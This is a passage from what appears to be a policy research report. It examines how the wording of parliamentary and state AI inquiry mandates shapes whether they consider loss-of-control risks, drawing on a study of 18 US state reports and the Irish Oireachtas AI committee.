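The British business committee fits this account well, given the order of its questions and its mandate. Chuck Schumer's forums, the only adoption-framed inquiry to examine loss of control, also fit, because he had named the danger in the speech that launched them. The case of Luc Thériault in Canada fits less easily. His worry about extinction led to the ethics committee's hearings, but nothing in the text of his motion reflects it, so anyone classifying mandates by their wording would miss it.

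The best evidence that a mandate's wording has an effect of its own would come from a mandate whose wording was accidental. Australia came fairly close in March 2024, when the parties seem to have cared more about who would run an AI committee than about whether its terms covered risks or uptake. Only one of the two proposed committees ever met, so the two can't be compared.

Researchers could test part of this question by sending several hundred AI specialists a draft call for evidence. Half would be randomly assigned a version about uptake and half a neutral one, and the researchers would count how many in each group would respond and how many would raise loss of control. Random assignment would keep the legislators' own worries from affecting the comparison. The experiment would show whether the wording deters people from writing submissions, but not what a committee does with them.

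### Which effects of wording are on record

The best-documented effect is that when an inquiry names a subject, someone writes about it. This happened with Schumer's topic of doomsday scenarios and Canada's theme of safe AI systems, although the Canadian advisers wrote mostly about trust and existing harms.

The three-year horizon of the House of Lords inquiry made longer-term dangers a low priority, although extinction still came up in the hearings and the report. Mandates also affect how reports are organized, as in the Australian Senate committee's chapter on risk.

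The effect of framing on witnesses is plausible but less certain. The company witnesses at the British human rights inquiry and the panels at the workforce hearings matched the mandates, but the match could equally be due to what the companies preferred to discuss or whom the committees' staff already knew.

None of the 16 inquiries has a documented case of a researcher staying away because of the wording, or of a committee refusing evidence on loss of control as irrelevant. Australian safety groups wrote to an inquiry even though its mandate was about uptake. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan shut people out by having no public call for evidence, which would have had the same effect under a neutral mandate. The wording limited members' questions least, and British MPs and peers raised catastrophe under mandates on workers and human rights.

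### Eighteen American state reports

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) provide a check from outside these cases. In *Regulating AI*, they searched for AI committees in all 50 US states, found 31, and analysed the 18 reports those committees had published, most of which date from 2023 to 2025.

They recorded every risk that a report explicitly mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to a category in the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents. They then compared how many of the state reports and how many of the 65 documents mentioned each category.

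| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 27% | 32% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The study gives the figure for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm as 13 per cent in its text and 16 per cent in its table. Only 16 per cent fits a whole number of reports (three of the 18).

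The state reports discussed overreliance, a form of passive loss of control, about as often as the research did, but they never mentioned active loss of control. State officials buy software for schools, courts and benefits offices, where they can see people trusting a computer too much. They have less reason to think about a developer's unreleased model.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. As Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, the 65 documents are in the repository because they sort AI risks into categories, and a catalogue of dangers will naturally list more of them. Some of the state reports were only five pages long. The study also covers reports but not hearings. Seven of the 16 national inquiries examined loss of control, but the same method would have found this in only two of them.

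The study can't show whether mandates affected which risks committees raised, because it did not compare the risks raised by committees with different missions. It only recorded each committee's stated mission. Of the 18 committees, 15 wanted responsible governance, 11 wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services, with many wanting more than one. A comparison would have been impossible for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, because every committee scored zero on it.

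The missions are still informative about harm-list and similar framings. None of the 15 committees concerned with responsible governance mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which suggests that a mandate going beyond economic gains is not enough to bring in loss of control. Connecticut's group had to recommend "ethical and equitable use" of AI by state government. That wording is about fairness, but it reflects the same assumption as adoption mandates, that AI becomes a problem when someone uses it. The three British harm-list inquiries all examined loss of control, but their attention to it may therefore be due more to their witnesses and members than to their framing.

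In the states too, the choice of witnesses, rather than framing, could explain how much attention reports gave to loss of control. Migineishvili and colleagues count 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. They also find that the state reports consistently discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and that no state mentioned any risks in agriculture.

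### Ireland's committee and its unchanging mandate

Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence is publishing a series of reports under the same mandate, so any change in its attention to loss of control must have a cause other than a change in its mandate.

The committee came out of an earlier inquiry that found its own subject too narrow. In October 2023, the enterprise and employment committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, reported on AI in the workplace and recommended a special committee to examine AI "beyond an employment perspective" (Oireachtas, 2023). Other inquiries could correct a narrow mandate in the same way, though the correction took 18 months in Ireland.

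The orders of reference appear in the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform's *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees* (2025). Dáil Éireann's *Report of the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform* (2025) records the motion, moved in the lower house on 30 April 2025, to appoint the committees on those terms. The AI committee must examine Ireland's approach to the "development, deployment, regulation, and ethical considerations" of AI and consider how that approach can support economic growth, innovation, public trust and social benefit while safeguarding rights and mitigating risks.

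Of the thirteen items that follow, about five concern gains, such as jobs, skills and keeping Ireland attractive to AI investors, about five concern harms or responsible use, such as bias, misuse and environmental damage, and the rest concern regulation and international governance. The mandate is almost evenly mixed, but growth and innovation come first among its aims, so an adoption framing fits best.

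The item on risks lists "cybersecurity threats, misinformation, and unemployment due to automation". Loss of control is absent, although another item includes human oversight of AI applications. The mandate still leaves plenty of room to consider it. The word "development" covers a company's work before release, and the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform introduced the list with the words "without prejudice to the generality" of the opening paragraph, which work much like a catch-all clause.

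The committee held hearings in five months of 2025 and published its first interim report that December, with 85 recommendations. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, the committee wanted an immediate, coordinated approach across government, led by a national AI Office due to open by August 2026. It also wanted to become permanent. Both proposals suit a mandate about a country's "approach" to AI. They cover who will be responsible for AI policy, but not how those responsible should treat a model that its developer can't control.

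The second interim report came out in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from one of the governing parties, highlighted the report's recommendation that a citizens' assembly consider how the country should deal with AI's effects. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, described those effects as a transformation of every sector of the economy, including education, health care and public services.

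By the autumn, Irish politicians were discussing a more extreme danger. *Minister says AI risks will be assessed* (Burne, 2026) reported that the minister Peter Burke had responded to a warning that AI could "kill all humans". A month later the committee was finalising its third interim report, and *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported an allegation that some members had tried to weaken it. The members were working under the same orders of reference, so the mandate had not settled how strong the report should be, whatever the disputed passages were about.

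The committee has 24 months from its first public meeting to deliver a final report, so the report is due around the middle of 2027. If it examines loss of control at length, that will be because of events, evidence or politics during those two years.
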